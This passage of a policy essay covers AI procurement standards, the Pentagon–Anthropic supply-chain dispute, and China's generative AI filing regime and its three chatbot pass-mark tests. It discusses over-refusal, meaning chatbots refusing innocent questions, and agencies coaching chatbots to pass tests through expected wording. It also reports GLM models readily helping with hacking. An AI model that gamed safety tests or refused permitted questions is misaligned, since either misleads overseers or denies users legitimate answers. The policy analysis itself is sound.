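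Other buyers can also copy the terms. In May 2026, Ontario's auditor cited NHS England's Class 1 requirement as a good example and advised Supply Ontario to study other countries' standards. Two months later, the MHRA decided that many scribes weren't medical devices. A buyer that copies a requirement should check what it achieves and whether it still applies.

### Who remains outside

Purchasing standards don't reach nudification sites or companion chatbots for teenagers, and private companies can ignore them unless they sell to the government.

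Even a buyer's own staff may bypass its rules. Ontario's government had approved one general AI chat service, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but unapproved sites accounted for 94% of staff use of popular AI chat sites between April and August 2025. In September 2024, an Ontario hospital had a privacy breach when an unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

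Small suppliers may not be able to afford the paperwork. The NHS register has grown from 19 to 30 suppliers, which suggests that its conditions haven't kept new suppliers out, but those conditions are also fairly easy to meet. A demanding accuracy test would exclude more suppliers, though a small firm with an accurate product might welcome the chance to prove its accuracy.

### Conditions that serve other ends

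Governments often use purchasing for aims other than safety. Ontario, for example, gives bidders points for local presence. A July 2025 US executive order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a buyer can also punish a supplier for keeping safety restrictions. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. It ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

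Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic requested a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

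The Pentagon has a reasonable case for not depending on a supplier that might restrict its product during a military operation. But it could have bought another company's model without calling Anthropic a security risk, a label that can also discourage contractors from using Claude.

GSA's March draft would have imposed a similar demand on ordinary suppliers. It gave the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any safety policies that conflicted with this. A small developer that barred customers from using its product for surveillance would have had to drop that policy for federal customers or give up the sale. GSA removed the licence from the draft in June.

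## China's pass marks for public AI services

China has set a minimum standard for almost every chatbot and image generator available to its public, whether the developer is Alibaba or a start-up with ten employees. This goes further than purchasing standards, which bind only companies that sell to the buyer.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must assess its safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials generally apply this phrase to all public-facing products and sometimes to tools for businesses, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*.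 In 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process.

Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt if they develop or use AI without offering it to the mainland public. A bank's internal tool, for example, normally needs no filing. The government can block foreign services that break the rules.

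### Filing a model or registering an app

A company must complete a full filing if it develops a model, fine-tunes one or runs its own copy, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* An app that only calls someone else's filed model needs a simpler registration with the local internet office. The maker of a study app would therefore register if it rented Qwen from Alibaba, but would have to file if it downloaded Qwen and fine-tuned it. In the EU, ordinary fine-tuning rarely makes a company responsible as a model provider.

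By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 apps, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They had filed 190 services by August 2024 and 748 by the end of 2025.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) cites a report that China had released more than 1,500 large models by the end of 2025, about twice the number of filed services. Many models are for research or internal use and never needed a filing, so the difference is not a count of failures. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate.

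An app must also display the name and filing number of the model it uses. A similar rule in the United States would let customers see whose model an app rents. But customers might not have learned that Cursor's Composer 2 came from a Kimi model, because a company that files a derivative may be able to list it under a new name.

### The three tests

The pass marks come from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document (TC260-003) published by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China kept the same marks in a national standard with the same title (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is officially only recommended, but it is hard to ignore because companies have to submit their test questions when they file.

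The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their physical or mental health. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical information and counselling.

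| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The developer has to update all three question banks at least once a month. The questions the chatbot must answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age and health. Without this third test, a company could pass the second by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive.

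Suppose a start-up trains its chatbot to be very cautious. The chatbot refuses 98% of the questions it must refuse (294 of 300) and easily passes that test. But it has learned to avoid any mention of Tibet or emperors, so it refuses innocent questions about geography and history. It refuses 12% of the questions it must answer (36 of 300). The limit is 5%, so the service fails.

The start-up then retrains the chatbot to be less cautious. Wrong refusals fall to 14, or 4.7%, and correct refusals to 287, or 95.7%. The chatbot now narrowly passes both tests, although it answers seven more questions it should refuse.

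The first test averages very different harms, which is a serious weakness. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk but only 20 for harm to someone's physical or mental health. Twenty questions are 1% of a bank of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten. A chatbot that encouraged self-harm in all ten answers could still score 99%. Ontario made the same mistake when it let points for a local office offset AI scribes' prescribing errors.

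### Who runs the tests

Developers write the questions and mark the answers themselves. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said essentially none had done so at the time of *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the 2024 draft of the national standard. TC260's 2024 document required three senior people, including the company's legal representative, to sign the report.

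Officials at the provincial internet office then run their own tests on the unreleased service, using accounts the company gives them. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC pays outside agencies to do this testing. If officials aren't satisfied, the company retrains the model and tries again. No company formally fails, but some may repeat this process for a long time.

The real pass mark is therefore partly secret and probably higher than the published one. The technology company NetEase, which sells compliance services, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000 and to have their models refuse at least 97% of forbidden ones. A 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, gave a range of 20,000 to 70,000 questions.

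A small industry now coaches chatbots to pass the tests, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Coaching makes a chatbot safer if the chatbot learns to handle a wide range of dangerous questions, but does little good if it learns only the expected wording. The tests consist of single questions and answers, so they would miss a companion chatbot that becomes harmful only after twenty messages. Bit Wise points out that they also require no red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into misbehaving.

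Retesting is less strict than testing before launch. The standard calls for developers to repeat their own assessment after an "important" update, but it doesn't define "important" or set a timetable for officials to retest. But lawyers described continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch.

### Enforcement and results

The CAC mostly uses yearly campaigns to look for services that skipped the process. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that the latest campaign removed more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents between April and early July, along with nine open-source datasets. In the first phase of the previous year's campaign, authorities removed about 3,500 products, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).

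The 14,000 removals are more than six times the number of filed services and registered apps combined. Many of the removed products may have been tiny, such as single characters on a chatbot platform, and some had broken rules unrelated to filing. Even so, the total suggests that many developers never file or register. In 2025 Shanghai's regulator was still removing tools that undress people in photographs, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

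Shanghai suspended several services that had skipped the assessment and produced pornographic or violent content, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged the founder of the companion app Alien Chat over pornographic content its AI generated. It adds that app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. Companion services need a further security assessment once they reach certain sizes, such as one million registered users.

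There is some evidence that the rules make chatbots safer. Researchers outside China found that Chinese chatbots produced less violence and pornography than American ones and were less likely to steer people towards self-harm, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reproduced in Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*. The pass marks may not be the reason, because pornography was already illegal in China and companies had long filtered it. The Singapore test of conversations about suicide included no Chinese chatbot, so it can't settle the question.

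### Why models that pass can still help attackers

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, is subject to this regime, yet foreign testers found that both models would readily help with hacking, and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks. Z.ai knew the Chinese tests well, having helped to draft the 2024 document under its earlier name, Zhipu AI.

The main reason is that the tests hardly cover this kind of misuse. The list of 31 risks doesn't explicitly include hacking or biological weapons, though an official might count some answers on these subjects as threats to national security. The questions a model must refuse only have to cover the political and discrimination risks. A model could therefore write code for a cyberattack on a bank whenever someone asked and still score 100% on refusals.

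The 2024 document told developers to "focus on" the risk that AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no questions or pass mark for this. Bit Wise found that the draft of the national standard dropped the passage.

The rules also apply to services in mainland China and don't mention the publication of weights. When someone in Chicago downloads GLM-5.3, the CAC has no service to inspect. China's political restrictions can still affect models downloaded abroad. The first test examines the model's own output before any filter changes it, which gives developers a reason to train political caution into the weights, and that caution remains in the downloaded copy until someone removes it.

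Newer Chinese guidance focuses more on these gaps but doesn't bind developers. TC260 published an updated AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding laws. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 also recommends that open-source developers and communities agree on prohibited uses, security obligations and rules for disclosing risks. Tse and colleagues' own framework covers only open models near the frontier.

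In November 2026, a committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, went further in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026), which recommends testing for dangerous abilities before deployment wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. The report defines frontier AI by its abilities, with no compute threshold. It also found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

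Binding rules may follow. China's planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on a national AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### What a floor elsewhere would have to settle

A country that copied China's method would first have to decide which failures count. Separate pass marks for each serious harm would work better than one average, because a 10% failure rate is much more serious for some harms than for others. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that Americans had about 12 million chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. If chatbots failed in 10% of those conversations, there would be about 1.2 million failures a year.

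The questions a model must answer should also be close to the harms in the test. China's list covers ordinary questions about history and culture. A list for companion chatbots would need to include questions from a teenager who is sad but not suicidal, and a list for hacking would need to include questions from a security team testing its own server.

Someone other than the developer should write the questions and keep them private. The testers should use ordinary customer accounts, unlike China's officials, who use accounts the company gives them.

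Frequent testing is expensive if people mark the answers. One round of China's three tests involves at least 1,600 answers if the first test is marked by hand. Repeating it every month for 1,245 services would produce about 2 million answers a month. At one minute each, marking them would take 33,200 hours, or roughly 200 full-time staff. Software could mark most of the answers, with people checking a sample, and the regulator could test popular services monthly and the rest once a year. A major model update should trigger a new test whatever the schedule.

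Free, downloadable models are the hardest case for a minimum standard. The standard can apply to anyone who offers such a model to the public, including hosts and app makers, as China's full filing already does. This would give hosts a reason to put filters back, but it wouldn't affect someone who runs the model at home.

For the most capable open models, the test would have to measure what the model can do after a skilled person has removed its refusals. If the model is then too dangerous, the only effective remedy is to delay or prevent its release, which is far more restrictive than making an app add a filter. That restriction makes sense only for models near the frontier, and a student who uploads a fine-tuned model with four billion parameters shouldn't need a filing.

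### The free-speech objection

China's system also censors, and critics could reasonably fear that any government with the power to test chatbots will use it to control what they say. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which three Chinese chatbots all followed the government's position on its political system and territorial claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recounts how a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality disappeared from a private message on WeChat, and argues that AI has made such control more powerful.

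A floor doesn't have to cover political content. A legislature could limit it to a short list of harms, such as encouraging suicide or making sexual images of real people without their consent, and require a new law to add to it. The regulator could publish its criteria, and companies could appeal to a court. Counting wrong refusals against a chatbot would also protect speech, since one that avoided lawful but awkward subjects would fail.

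These limits reduce the danger but don't remove it. Democratic governments also want influence over what chatbots say, as the American order on "ideological neutrality" in federal purchasing shows, and a later legislature could lengthen the list. Other countries have most reason to avoid the part of China's system that lets an official hold back a service until satisfied. For ordinary chatbots, a regulator could instead test services already on the market and go to court when one fails. Some people would be harmed before the regulator acted, but the government would have to justify each restriction in public.

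American courts might reject even a narrow minimum standard. At an early stage of the Setzer case, the judge declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but the case settled before a higher court could rule on this. A design rule, such as one requiring a crisis referral, would probably be easier to defend than a rule about which opinions a chatbot may express.

### The burden on small developers

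A company that files its own model in China needs at least 3,000 test questions and is advised to keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and update it every week. Alibaba can give this work to a dedicated team, but a start-up with ten employees may have to take people off its product. Even a two-month wait for filing is also long for a start-up with little cash. Beijing's government says it has cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

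Large companies may also shape the standard to suit themselves. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 version. Leland's warning about industries that set their own standards applies here, because a rule that Alibaba can afford to follow much more easily than a newcomer can protects Alibaba.

The simpler registration suits many small firms because a company that builds an app on a filed model avoids most of the work of filing. With 955 registrations, many appear to have chosen this route. However, it also makes small developers more dependent on large ones, and it does not help a firm whose product needs its own fine-tuned model.

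A regulator could reduce the cost further by writing the questions and running the tests itself. The start-up would then only have to provide access and fix the problems the testers found. The government could pay for this, or companies could pay a fee based on revenue, so that a small firm with a safe product wouldn't need a compliance department to prove it. Some companies still couldn't afford to make their products safe enough. The floor is meant to close a companion app for teenagers that can't stay in business without encouraging some of them to harm themselves.
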